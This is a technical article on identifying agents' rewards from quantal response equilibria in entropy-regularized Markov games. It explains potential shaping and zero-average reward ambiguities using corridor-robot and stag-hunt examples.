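# Identifying agents' rewards from quantal response equilibria in entropy-regularized Markov games

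## Markov games, noisy choice and the single-agent result

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which is a number for each action in each situation, and an algorithm finds behaviour that collects a lot of it. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out which reward could have produced an agent's behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether optimal behaviour reveals the coefficients of a quadratic cost. Economists took it up in the 1970s to recover people's and firms' preferences from their choices.

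A good record of an agent's behaviour is enough to imitate it, but not to predict what it will do after its circumstances change. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that decision rules change when the environment does, so a rule fitted to old data can fail in the new conditions a forecaster needs it for. The agent's reward, unlike its decision rule, should stay the same when the environment changes.

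Most of the theory concerns a single agent. But when firms set prices or drivers merge into traffic, each one's behaviour depends on everyone's rewards, because the others are also making choices. The standard model of such situations is the Markov game.

### The game

A Markov game has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition law P and a reward function for each agent. At each step, all agents see the current state s and act at the same time. Their choices form the joint action a. Agent i receives the reward r_i(s,a), which economists call the period payoff, and the next state is s' with probability P(s'|s,a). Agent i's policy π_i(a_i|s) is the probability that it takes action a_i in state s, and the agents randomize independently of one another. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is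 worth about a third of the same reward now. With only one agent, the game is a Markov decision process, the usual setting of reinforcement learning.

Two delivery robots share a narrow corridor that is either clear or jammed. At each step, each robot can go or wait. If both go while the corridor is clear, it jams; otherwise it stays clear. A jam lasts until both robots wait in the same step. In the clear state, a robot that goes alone earns 2, two robots that go together earn −1 each, and a robot that waits earns 0. All rewards in the jammed state are 0. Whether a robot should go depends on how much it values future rewards and how often the other robot goes.

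### Paying an agent for its own randomness

An agent that maximizes discounted reward and nothing else has no reason to take any action but the best one. To describe an agent that favours better actions without always taking the best, the theory adds a bonus for randomness. The measure of randomness is entropy,

H(π_i(·|s)) = −Σ π_i(a_i|s) log π_i(a_i|s),

where the sum runs over agent i's actions. It is 0 for an agent that always does the same thing, and log 2 ≈ 0.69 for one that splits evenly between two actions. The entropy-regularized value of state s to agent i is then

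V_i(s) = E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r_i(s_t,a_t) + τ_i H(π_i(·|s_t)) ) | s_0 = s ].

The temperature τ_i sets the size of the bonus, which each agent receives only for its own entropy. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) write the two-player case the same way in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

To see what such an agent does, hold the other agents' policies still. Agent i's expected value for taking a_i in state s is

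Q_i(s,a_i) = E[ r_i(s,a) + γV_i(s') | s, a_i ],

where the expectation runs over what the others do and over the next state. In each state the agent looks for probabilities m(a_i), adding up to one, that maximize Σ m(a_i) Q_i(s,a_i) + τ_i H(m). At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each probability must equal the same constant κ:

Q_i(s,a_i) − τ_i log m(a_i) − τ_i = κ for every action a_i.

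So log m(a_i) is Q_i(s,a_i)/τ_i plus a number that does not vary with the action. Rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one gives the logit soft best response,

π_i(a_i|s) = exp(Q_i(s,a_i)/τ_i) / Σ_b exp(Q_i(s,b)/τ_i),

with b running over agent i's actions. Entropy is strictly concave, so no other choice does as well. Every action gets some probability. A high temperature flattens the choice towards an even split, and as the temperature falls to zero the agent settles on its best action. Putting the formula back into the objective gives the value of the state, V_i(s) = τ_i log Σ_b exp(Q_i(s,b)/τ_i), and taking logarithms of the policy then gives

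τ_i log π_i(a_i|s) = Q_i(s,a_i) − V_i(s).

An observer can use this equation to infer differences in value from how often an agent chooses each action. If a robot with τ = 1 goes four times as often as it waits, then going is worth log 4 ≈ 1.39 more to it than waiting, including the value of what happens afterwards.

### Quantal response equilibrium

In a game, agents respond to one another. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) applied the statistical models that economists already used for individual choices to one-shot games, assuming that every player correctly anticipates how noisy the others' choices are.

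Their construction, which Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) restate step by step in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, uses random payoff perturbations instead of an entropy bonus. Each player has an expected payoff for each action, given how the others play. A random perturbation with mean zero is added to each expected payoff, and the player takes the action with the highest perturbed payoff. Averaging over the perturbations turns expected payoffs into choice probabilities, and McKelvey and Palfrey call this mapping the quantal response function. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a fixed point, a set of choice probabilities that the quantal response functions reproduce when players expect each other to follow them. If the perturbations are independent draws from an extreme value distribution, the response function is the logit formula above. The perturbation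 might represent a calculation error or a motive the modeller left out, and the logit formula is the same under either interpretation as it is with an entropy bonus.

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a QRE always exists and fitted the model to laboratory data. They also showed that, as the noise vanishes, logit QREs approach Nash equilibria, in which every player does the best they can given what the others do. The centipede game shows why such a model is appealing. Two players take turns either passing a growing pot or taking the larger share and ending the game. In Nash equilibrium, the first player takes at once. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, report that the first player did so in fewer than a tenth of laboratory games.

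The 1995 paper dealt with games that end after one simultaneous move. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) extended the idea to games with several moves. In a Markov game, a QRE is a set of policies in which every agent plays a soft best response to the others in every state. A game can have more than one QRE.

Suppose first that the robots in the corridor care only about the current step (γ = 0). If the other robot goes with probability p, going is worth 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p and waiting is worth 0. In a symmetric QRE, p therefore solves the fixed-point equation p = 1/(1 + exp(−(2 − 3p)/τ)). The solution is p ≈ 0.57 at τ = 1 and about 0.65 at τ = 0.1, and it approaches the Nash value of 2/3 as τ falls to zero. If the robots also look ahead, with γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, each goes about 55% of the time in the clear corridor, slightly less than at γ = 0 because of the prospect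 of a jam. In the jammed corridor, each goes about 46% of the time, so they lean towards waiting.

Goeree and colleagues and most of the experimental work use λ for precision, the inverse of temperature, so a larger λ means less noisy choice. Cao and colleagues use λ for the temperature itself, so a larger λ means noisier choice.

### What one agent's behaviour reveals

With a single agent the subscripts drop out, and Cao and colleagues determined exactly how much the agent's behaviour reveals about its reward. Their observer can watch indefinitely, so the frequency of each action in each state converges to the policy π, and the frequency of each next state converges to the transition law P. Noisy choice helps here because the agent sometimes tries every action, which lets the observer see where each one leads, provided the agent can reach every state. The observer also knows γ and τ, so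 the reward is the only unknown.

Start from τ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and write out Q(s,a) as r(s,a) + γE[V(s')|s,a]. Rearranging gives

r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')|s,a].

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side of the formula except V, and by the theorem, the data do not restrict V. For any function v of the state, exactly one reward yields the observed policy and has v as its value function. Substituting v for V in the formula gives that reward.

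That there is at most one such reward is plain from the formula. The other half needs a check, since an arbitrary v might turn out not to be the value of the reward built from it. Build r from v. Then r(s,a) + γE[v(s')|s,a] equals τ log π(a|s) + v(s), and feeding this into the equation for the value of a state gives τ log Σ_a π(a|s) exp(v(s)/τ), which is v(s), because the probabilities add up to one. So v solves the value equation. Could the true value V be some other solution? Let g be the difference (V − v)/τ. Subtracting the two equations leaves

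exp(g(s)) = Σ_a π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s')|s,a]).

In the state where g is smallest, the right-hand side is at least exp(γ min g), so min g ≥ γ min g. Since γ < 1, the minimum cannot be negative. The same argument in the state where g is largest shows that the maximum cannot be positive. Hence g is zero everywhere and V = v. The policy is also correct, because the soft best response to r is exp((Q − V)/τ) = π.

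Counting parameters gives the same answer. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward consists of |S|·|A| numbers. The policy provides only |A| − 1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities sum to 1. That leaves |S| numbers undetermined, one for each state.

Therefore, if two rewards fit the same policy, one derived from v and the other from v', the second equals the first plus γE[Φ(s')|s,a] − Φ(s), where Φ = v − v'. Adding a term of this form is called potential shaping. It adds reward when the agent moves towards states with high Φ and subtracts reward when the agent leaves them, so over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel except for an amount that depends on the starting state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced shaping of this form as a way to give learning agents hints without changing what is optimal,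 and showed that no other additive change preserves optimal policies in every environment. Cao and colleagues' theorem shows that in one fixed environment with noisy choice, shaping accounts for all of the ambiguity in the reward.

How much harm can it do? Leave one robot alone in the corridor, and suppose that going now causes a jam half the time while waiting never does. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, the robot goes on 80% of its visits to the clear state. Two of the rewards that fit this behaviour, both with v = 0 for the jammed state, are these:

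| v for the clear state | Reward for going | Reward for waiting | How often it goes if the corridor can no longer jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 80% |
| −4 | −2.42 | −2.01 | 40% |

Under the first reward, the robot goes because it likes going. Under the second, it would earn more immediately by waiting, but it goes because it prefers a jammed corridor to a clear one. We cannot distinguish the two rewards by watching the robot in this corridor, however long we watch. But they would lead to opposite behavior if the corridor were widened so that going never caused a jam. The first row, with v constant, treats log-probabilities as rewards, which is correct only for an agent that ignores the future. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume such an agent.

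The result carries over to other settings with little change. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same family of rewards for continuous states. The ambiguity is greater if the task ends after a fixed number of steps and the reward may change from one step to the next, because the observer may then choose a new function v at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) work with this version in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*.

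Cao and colleagues show that observing the agent act on the same reward under a second, sufficiently different transition law or discount factor can determine the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) states "sufficiently different" as a rank condition, which requires a matrix built from the two transition laws and discount factors to have rank 2|S| − 1.

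### Why perfect play reveals less

An agent that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about its Q-values than a perfect maximizer does, because its choice probabilities give an equation for each pair of actions rather than an inequality. If a perfect maximizer always goes, the observer learns only that Q(s,go) ≥ Q(s,wait), not how large the gap is. If the robot goes 80% of the time, the gap is exactly τ log 4.

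Inequalities are weak evidence about an agent's reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterizes all the rewards under which a given policy is exactly optimal. For rewards that depend only on the state, Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the condition that the state following the chosen action must be worth at least as much, on average, as the state that would follow any other action. Any constant reward, including zero, meets this condition for every policy.

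Rewards are harder to identify with several agents. Freihaut and Ramponi use the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare, and hunting stag succeeds only if both choose it. An observer who sees both always hunt stag learns only that, when one hunter hunts stag, the other's reward for stag is at least as high as for hare. The data don't constrain the rewards when the other hunter chooses hare. Freihaut and Ramponi give two games that fit the same behavior but are not stag hunts. In the first, stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does. In the second, the outcomes where one hunts stag and the other hunts hare are also equilibria.

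The advantage of noise has a practical limit. If the robot's temperature falls from 1 to 0.1 while the gap between going and waiting stays at log 4, the robot waits only about once in a million visits. The equation still holds, but an observer would need millions of visits to use it. With any realistic amount of data, the observer can learn only the inequality.

### The question for several agents

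In a Markov game, every agent's policy satisfies its own version of the equation τ log π = Q − V, but Q_i is now an average over the other agents' actions, and the observer sees each agent respond only to the mixture of actions the others actually play. A robot in the shared corridor has eight rewards, one for each of the four joint actions in each of the two states, but its policy gives only two independent numbers. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) poses the inverse problem of finding every reward function for which the observed pair of policies is a QRE, for two agents with directly opposed interests. The general problem, for any number of agents with any mix of interests, is to find which rewards r_1, …, r_n make the observed policies a QRE and what all of those rewards have in common.

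## What one observed equilibrium reveals about each agent's reward

Each agent in a QRE responds to the other agents' actual policies, which an observer with unlimited data also knows. The observer can therefore apply the single-agent result to each agent in turn, treating the others as part of its environment.

### The problem each agent faces

Fix the policies of everyone except agent i, and write a_−i for the others' actions. In state s they play a_−i with probability π_−i(a_−i|s), which is the product of their separate probabilities. Because all agents move at once and randomize independently, these odds are the same whichever action agent i picks. So agent i responds to two averages. One is its averaged reward,

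r̄_i(s,a_i) = Σ π_−i(a_−i|s) r_i(s,a_i,a_−i),

and the other is the averaged transition law,

P̄_i(s'|s,a_i) = Σ π_−i(a_−i|s) P(s'|s,a_i,a_−i),

where both sums run over everything the others might do. Written with these averages, the expected value of an action is

Q_i(s,a_i) = r̄_i(s,a_i) + γ Σ P̄_i(s'|s,a_i) V_i(s'),

with the sum now over next states. This is the equation for a single agent in a Markov decision process with reward r̄_i and transition law P̄_i, which Freihaut and Ramponi call the induced MDP. Substituting it into τ_i log π_i(a_i|s) = Q_i(s,a_i) − V_i(s) and rearranging gives the central formula:

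r̄_i(s,a_i) = τ_i log π_i(a_i|s) + V_i(s) − γE[V_i(s')|s,a_i].

The observer can compute the expectation for any candidate V_i by averaging P using the observed policies. Only V_i is unknown, and Cao and colleagues' theorem applies unchanged to the induced problem. For each function V_i of the state, exactly one averaged reward produces the policy π_i and has V_i as its value function.

The converse also holds. For any choice of V_i for each agent, the formula gives averaged rewards, and the observed policies are a QRE under any joint-action rewards with those averages. So a reward for agent i is feasible exactly when its average satisfies the formula for some V_i.

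The condition on agent 1's reward contains agent 2's policy but not agent 2's reward. An observer who knew agent 2's reward would therefore learn nothing more about agent 1's reward, unless some assumption linked the two.

### Different rewards with the same average

In the shared corridor, with γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, each robot goes on 55% of its visits to the clear state. A robot that goes earns −1 if the other goes too and 2 if the other waits, so its averaged reward for going is 0.55 × (−1) + 0.45 × 2 = 0.35. Suppose the observer somehow knows the correct V_i and recovers the 0.35 exactly. Many pairs of rewards have that average. Here are three of them, with the reward for waiting at 0 throughout:

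| Reward for going if the other goes | Reward for going if the other waits | Averaged reward for going | How often it goes if the other robot always waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.35 | 88% |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 59% |
| 2 | −1.67 | 0.35 | 16% |

The first row is the true reward. The second reward doesn't depend on what the other robot does, and the third is higher when the robots are together. A robot would behave identically under all three as long as the other robot keeps to its policy. If the other robot always waited, the clear corridor would never jam, so only the immediate reward would matter, and the three rewards would lead to very different behavior.

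This ambiguity arises because the robots move simultaneously. Each robot chooses without seeing the other's move, so its choices depend on its rewards only through their average over the other's mixture of moves. If it saw the other's move first, that move would be part of the state, and the observer would have a separate choice frequency for each of the other's moves.

An averaged reward is still enough for some predictions, such as how a robot would respond to a fee for going if the other robot's behaviour stayed the same. Normally the other robot would react, which would change the weights in the average. This is a serious limitation, because the reason for wanting rewards instead of policies was to predict behaviour after circumstances change.

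Freihaut and Ramponi write the feasible set for two agents in a form that makes the freedom explicit. Choose V_1 and choose agent 1's rewards against all but one of agent 2's actions. The reward against the remaining action b is then

r_1(s,a,b) = [ r̄_1(s,a) − Σ π_2(b'|s) r_1(s,a,b') ] / π_2(b|s),

where the sum runs over the actions b' other than b. The division by π_2(b|s) matters when agent 2 rarely plays b. If it plays b 1% of the time, an increase of 1 in agent 1's reward against everything else can be offset by a decrease of 99 in its reward against b. In the other direction, a change of 1 in the reward against b moves the average by only 0.01. Observed play therefore says very little about what an agent wants in situations that the others seldom create.

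### Counting equations and unknowns

How large is the feasible set? Agent i's reward consists of |S||A| numbers, where |A| is the number of joint actions. Its policy gives one equation for each state and each action beyond the first:

Q_i(s,a_i) − Q_i(s,a_i⁰) = τ_i log[ π_i(a_i|s) / π_i(a_i⁰|s) ],

where a_i⁰ is some fixed reference action. That makes |S|(|A_i| − 1) equations. They are linear in the rewards, even though finding a QRE from given rewards is a nonlinear problem. Once the policies are known, V_i is the expected discounted sum of agent i's rewards and entropy bonuses along paths whose probabilities are also known, so it is a weighted sum of rewards plus a constant.

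With two agents, three states and two actions per agent, agent 1's reward has 3 × 4 = 12 numbers. Its policy gives 3 equations, which leaves 9 numbers undetermined. Six of these are undetermined because averaging over agent 2's actions reduces the 12 joint-action rewards to 6. The other three are the values of V_1 in the three states. A single agent with the same states and two actions would have only the ambiguity in the state values.

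Economists reached this count for dynamic games well before the work on multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning. Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler (2008), in *Asymptotic Least Squares Estimators for Dynamic Games*, studied firms that receive private random shocks to their payoffs and choose simultaneously in each period. With N firms, K + 1 actions per firm and m_s states, the firms' payoffs contain N·m_s·(K + 1)^N numbers. Proposition 2 shows that at most N·m_s·K of these can be identified, even if the observer knows the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks. The result also holds for known shock distributions other than the one that produces logit choice, so a different model of the noise would not remove the shortfall.

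More players make matters worse. Suppose each firm decides every year whether to be in a market, and the state records which firms were in it the year before. With N firms there are 2^N states and 2^N joint actions:

| Firms | Reward numbers per firm | Equations per firm | Undetermined per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 56 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 32 | 992 |

The number of equations equals a quarter of the number of unknowns with two firms, but only about 3% with five. The share falls because each extra firm doubles the number of joint actions in each state, and each joint action can give a firm a different reward, while the firm still makes only one choice per state, between in and out. The number of states also grows, but this doesn't cause the fall, because each new state adds equations as well as unknowns.

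The simplest link between the agents' rewards is direct opposition, where one player's gain is the other's loss and a single payoff table describes both. This halves the number of unknowns, but one equilibrium still doesn't determine them. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* counts the equations for a one-shot game of this kind, with m actions for one player and n for the other. Both players' choices depend on the same table, which gives m + n − 2 equations for mn payoffs and leaves (m − 1)(n − 1) + 1 of them undetermined. That is 4 equations for 9 payoffs in a three-by-three game, and 18 for 100 in a ten-by-ten game. The paper gets a unique answer only by also assuming that the payoffs depend on a small number of parameters.

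*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that a single fixed pair of policies can be insufficient even for learning a reward that approximately reproduces an agent's best responses to others, which is a weaker aim than recovering the exact reward. *MA-UITD* (2026), which infers rewards from recordings of continuous social behaviour, has a weaker aim still. It seeks a representative reward under which the recorded actions are more likely than the alternatives, without claiming that this is the true reward.

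### One Nash equilibrium of a coordination game

Agents that play a Nash equilibrium without noise reveal even less. Freihaut and Ramponi define the feasible set for this case with inequalities under which no agent, in any state, could do better by switching to another policy while the others kept theirs. Zero rewards always satisfy these inequalities, as they do with a single agent. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) notes the same degenerate solution for one-shot games and estimates the whole set of feasible payoffs instead of picking one payoff table. Under a QRE, zero rewards would make every agent choose each of its actions with equal probability, so any unequal probabilities rule out zero rewards.

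In a pure Nash equilibrium, each agent always takes the same action in a given state, so comparing an agent's immediate rewards leaves out its rewards against actions that the others never take. An observer could therefore mistake the stag hunt for a different kind of game.

Freihaut and Ramponi extend the example to a Markov game to show the consequences such a mistake can have. Two players each begin by choosing one of two actions. If their choices match, they move to a state that gives each of them a reward of 1 at every later step, with a separate state for each matching pair. If the choices differ, they move to a state where the reward is always 0. The observer sees both players choose the first action.

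One feasible reward pays 1 per step in the state that follows a mismatch. Matching on the first action remains an equilibrium under that reward, but both kinds of mismatch are also equilibria. If new agents train on this recovered reward and settle on one of its three pure equilibria at random, they mismatch two times out of three. In the real game, either agent could then have gained 1 at every later step by choosing differently, a discounted total of 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. The loss is of order 1/(1 − γ), even though the observer saw the equilibrium perfectly and the recovered reward explains it.

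Freihaut and Ramponi first propose requiring a reward to explain every Nash equilibrium of the true game. This would exclude many of the bad rewards, but an observer rarely sees more than one equilibrium, and computing even one is intractable in general. They then propose observing a QRE instead.

### The stag hunt with noisy hunters

In the general stag hunt, a hunter earns A if both hunt stag, C for hunting stag alone, B for hunting hare while the other hunts stag, and D if both hunt hare. Let A = 3, D = 1 and B = C = 0 for both hunters, and let the game last one step. Hunter 1 has inverse temperature 0.5 and hunter 2 has inverse temperature 1, so hunter 1 is noisier. If the other hunts stag with probability p, stag is worth 3p and hare is worth 1 − p, a difference of 4p − 1. In the QRE,

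log[p_1/(1 − p_1)] = 0.5(4p_2 − 1) and log[p_2/(1 − p_2)] = 4p_1 − 1.

The solution is p_1 ≈ 0.784 and p_2 ≈ 0.894. An observer who knows these frequencies and the inverse temperatures, but not the payoffs, can write down two equations for the advantage of hare over stag:

0.894(B − A) + 0.106(D − C) = −2.58

0.784(B − A) + 0.216(D − C) = −2.14

The right-hand sides are the hunters' log-odds of hare against stag, divided by their inverse temperatures and computed before rounding. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (B − A) − (D − C) = −4, and substituting back gives B − A = −3 and D − C = 1. Stag is the better reply to stag, and hare to hare, so the observer correctly concludes that the game is a stag hunt. The observer still can't determine the four payoffs, because adding a constant to both A and B, or to both C and D, leaves these differences unchanged.

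This works only because the two hunters share one payoff table but have different temperatures. They hunt stag at different rates, so each faces a different mixture of actions, and the same two unknowns appear with different weights in their equations. With equal temperatures, both would hunt stag equally often and the two equations would be identical.

Even here, the answer is sensitive to small errors. If the observer measured p_2 as 0.904 instead of 0.894, the same calculation would put D − C at about −0.06, and hare would no longer be the better reply to hare. A mistake about the temperatures, which is easy to make because λ is used in two ways, changes the answer more. An observer who took 0.5 and 1 to be temperatures would get B − A ≈ 0.8 and D − C ≈ −12.7 from the same frequencies, which describes a game where each hunter wants to do the opposite of the other.

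Now drop the assumption of a shared table. Each hunter has its own pair of unknowns and only one equation, and the observed frequencies fit all of these games exactly:

| Game | Hunter 1: hare minus stag, if the other hunts stag | Hunter 1: hare minus stag, if the other hunts hare | Hunter 2: hare minus stag, if the other hunts stag | Hunter 2: hare minus stag, if the other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
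| Stag hunt | −3 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Stag is always better | −2.58 | −2.58 | −2.14 | −2.14 |
| Each prefers to do the opposite | 1 | −32.9 | 1 | −13.5 |

In the last game, a hunter would prefer hare if he were sure the other would hunt stag. Both still hunt stag most of the time, because both hunting hare would be so bad for them. Observing a QRE isn't enough to determine what kind of game the agents are playing.

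The last game requires very large payoffs, however. Suppose the observer knows that no reward is larger than 3 in absolute value, so no two rewards differ by more than 6. The equations then imply that stag is the better reply to stag, by at least 2.17 for hunter 1 and 1.07 for hunter 2, which rules out the game of opposites. Hare may or may not be the better reply to hare, so the first two games both remain possible.

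This may help to explain a more encouraging result in Freihaut and Ramponi's simulations. They repeatedly picked a reward that fitted the observed equilibrium of their two-player coordination game and compared its equilibria with the true ones, 10,000 times in all. Rewards recovered from a Nash equilibrium often had new pure equilibria. Those recovered from a QRE had none, and they were more strongly correlated with the true rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi attribute this to the noise, which makes the agents try every action. Their theory also assumes bounded rewards, and excluding the new equilibria in the stag hunt requires both the noise and a bound.

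They also argue for QREs on the grounds that entropy regularization leaves a game with only one equilibrium. This is true of the stag hunt at the temperatures above, but not in general. If both hunters have temperature 0.2, the same payoffs allow three QREs, in which each hunter hunts stag about 1% of the time, 17% of the time or almost always. The averaged-reward formula holds at all three, since it requires only that the observed policies form some QRE. But an observer who had recovered the payoffs exactly would still need more information to predict which QRE the hunters would play.

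## Reward changes that behaviour cannot reveal

Suppose that two rewards for agent i, r_i and r_i', both fit the observed equilibrium. An observer who infers r_i' when the true reward is r_i makes an error of d = r_i' − r_i. Some such errors never affect predictions of play in the same environment, but others make those predictions wrong as soon as another agent changes its policy.

### Splitting the difference

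Both rewards satisfy the averaged-reward formula with the same policies but with different value functions, V_i and V_i'. Subtracting one formula from the other cancels the log-probabilities. Writing Φ for V_i − V_i', and d̄ for the average of d over the others' observed actions, what remains is

d̄(s,a_i) = γE[Φ(s')|s,a_i] − Φ(s).

Now compare d with the potential shaping term for the same Φ, computed for each joint action:

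F(s,a) = γE[Φ(s')|s,a] − Φ(s).

The average of F over the others' observed actions also equals the right-hand side above, so the remainder z = d − F averages to zero for every state and every action of agent i. Any two rewards that fit the equilibrium therefore differ by a shaping term plus a zero-average term. Conversely, adding any shaping term and any zero-average term to a reward that fits the equilibrium gives another that fits, because the new reward's average still satisfies the formula, with V_i − Φ as the value function.

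There is only one way to make the split. If a shaping term had zero average itself, then Φ(s) would equal γE[Φ(s')|s,a_i] in every state. In the state where Φ is largest in absolute value, this is impossible unless Φ is zero, because γ is below 1. The dimensions therefore add up. Φ supplies |S| free numbers. For each state and each action of agent i, z has one number per joint action of the others and must meet one condition, which leaves |S||A_i|(|A_−i| − 1) free numbers, where |A_−i| is the number of joint actions the others have. The total is

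|S| + |S||A_i|(|A_−i| − 1) = |S||A| − |S|(|A_i| − 1),

which is exactly the gap between unknowns and equations. In the shared corridor, each robot's six undetermined numbers consist of two from shaping and four from zero-average terms.

| Change to agent i's reward | Free numbers in the corridor | When agent i's behaviour is sure to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | 2 | Whatever the others do |
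| Zero-average term | 4 | Only while the others keep to their observed policies |

### A separate potential for each agent

Give each agent i its own function Φ_i and add the corresponding shaping term to its reward. Along any path of states s_0, s_1, s_2, …, the added rewards sum to

Σ_t γ^t ( γΦ_i(s_{t+1}) − Φ_i(s_t) ) = −Φ_i(s_0),

because each Φ_i(s_t) after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The entropy bonus doesn't change, since it depends only on the policy. So under every joint policy, V_i(s) and Q_i(s,a_i) both fall by Φ_i(s). The soft best response depends only on differences between Q-values in the same state, and these stay the same whatever the other agents do. Every agent's response to every possible set of opposing policies survives, and so does every QRE, including those the observer has not seen. The functions Φ_i need not be related to each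 other in any way.

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) used the same cancellation to prove that shaping the rewards of any number of agents leaves the Nash equilibria of a Markov game unchanged. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) proved this too, along with a converse. If an added reward depends on the current and next state but does not have the shaping form, there is some game in which it changes the equilibrium. The proof constructs a game in which one player can reach a final state directly or through an intermediate state, and the other players' actions have no effect. The original reward for the direct route is half the amount by which the added reward departs from the shaping form, so adding the reward makes the player switch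 from the direct route to the detour.

The converse applies only to reward additions that must preserve equilibria in every game. It doesn't rule out other additions, such as zero-average terms, that only have to preserve one equilibrium of one game.

Shaping can affect which equilibrium agents reach when they are still learning. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with two Q-learning agents, which estimate Q-values from experience. The first agent chooses between a safe branch that pays 9 and a risky branch that pays 10 if both agents then choose the same action and −10 if they don't. Without shaping, the agents settled on the outcome worth 10 in 72% of cases. They always did so with potentials that rewarded progress towards coordination, but settled on the safe branch with potentials that favoured a mismatch. All of these outcomes are equilibria of the original game. Other agents, given a bonus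 for mismatching that was not of the shaping form, learned to mismatch, which is not an equilibrium.

Devlin and Kudenko also extended a single-agent result by Eric Wiewiora to several learners. A Q-learner with shaping makes the same choices, with the same probabilities, as one without shaping whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ_i(s). Watching the agents learn therefore doesn't reveal Φ_i to an observer who doesn't know their initial Q-values.

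All this assumes that the transition law doesn't change, as it did when the corridor was widened for the single robot.

### Terms that average to zero

A zero-average term z cancels out against the mixture of actions that the others played while the observer was watching. Suppose they switch from π_−i to some other policies π'_−i. The term then adds

Σ [π'_−i(a_−i|s) − π_−i(a_−i|s)] z(s,a_i,a_−i)

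to agent i's averaged reward for a_i. This is usually not zero, and it usually differs from one action to the next. The effect grows with the size of z and with how far the others have moved from their old behaviour.

In the earlier stag hunt, stag is worth 3 more than hare if the other hunter hunts stag and 1 less if the other hunts hare. If both hunters have τ = 1, each hunts stag about 94% of the time in the symmetric QRE, and stag's expected advantage is 2.76. A reward under which stag is worth 2.76 more than hare whatever the other hunter does would fit the observed play equally well. It lowers stag's reward by 0.24 when the other hunts stag and raises it by 3.76 when the other hunts hare, and these changes cancel on average at the observed frequencies.

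The two rewards predict different responses to a new partner:

| How often the partner hunts stag | Hunter's rate of stag under the true reward | Hunter's rate of stag if stag always pays 2.76 more |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 95% | 94% |
| 94% (observed) | 94% | 94% |
| Half the time | 73% | 94% |
| Never | 27% | 94% |

Watching the hunter with a partner who always hunts stag would hardly help an observer tell the rewards apart. If the partner always hunted hare, an observer who had chosen the wrong reward would expect the hunter to keep hunting stag, but he would mostly stop.

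Equilibria can disappear as well. Suppose that, of the three QREs at τ = 0.2, the observer sees the one in which both hunters almost always hunt stag, and fits it with a reward that is always 3 higher for stag than for hare. Each hunter then has the same best response whatever the other does, so the fitted game has only one QRE and loses the two in which the hunters mostly hunt hare.

This matters to anyone who wants to act on a recovered reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* considers a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who makes a soft best response to it. The leader chooses between actions a_1 and a_2, and earns 1 whenever the follower chooses b_1 over b_2. Suppose the leader has always mixed a_1 and a_2 equally. In one game, the follower earns 0.5 more from b_1 than from b_2 when the leader plays a_1, and 0.5 less when the leader plays a_2. In the other, the signs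 are reversed. Both followers choose b_1 half the time, so even unlimited data from the old policy can't distinguish the two games. But if the leader switches to always playing a_1, at an inverse temperature of 1, the first follower chooses b_1 62% of the time and the second 38%. The leader should therefore move towards a_1 in the first game and towards a_2 in the second. The paper proves that a pair like this exists for every starting mixture. At this inverse temperature, whatever policy the leader picks, its losses in the two games add up to at least 0.23.

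Justin Fu, Tacchetti, Perolat and Bachrach showed how to break multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning into one single-agent problem per agent, but observed that rewards learned naively in this way tend to lack insightful structure. Zero-average terms are also one possible explanation for this. Each single-agent problem involves only the reward averaged over the other agents' actions, so it gives no reason to prefer the true dependence on those actions over any other with the same average.

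Some zero-average terms are easy to mistake for potential shaping. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) assumes that each agent has an intrinsic reward that depends only on the state and its own action. If agents care only about their own intrinsic rewards, a single QRE determines each reward only up to terms of the form γE[φ(s')|s,a_i] − φ(s), where the next state is averaged over the other agents' equilibrium play. These terms differ from potential shaping by a zero-average term, because shaping in a game depends on where each joint action leads.

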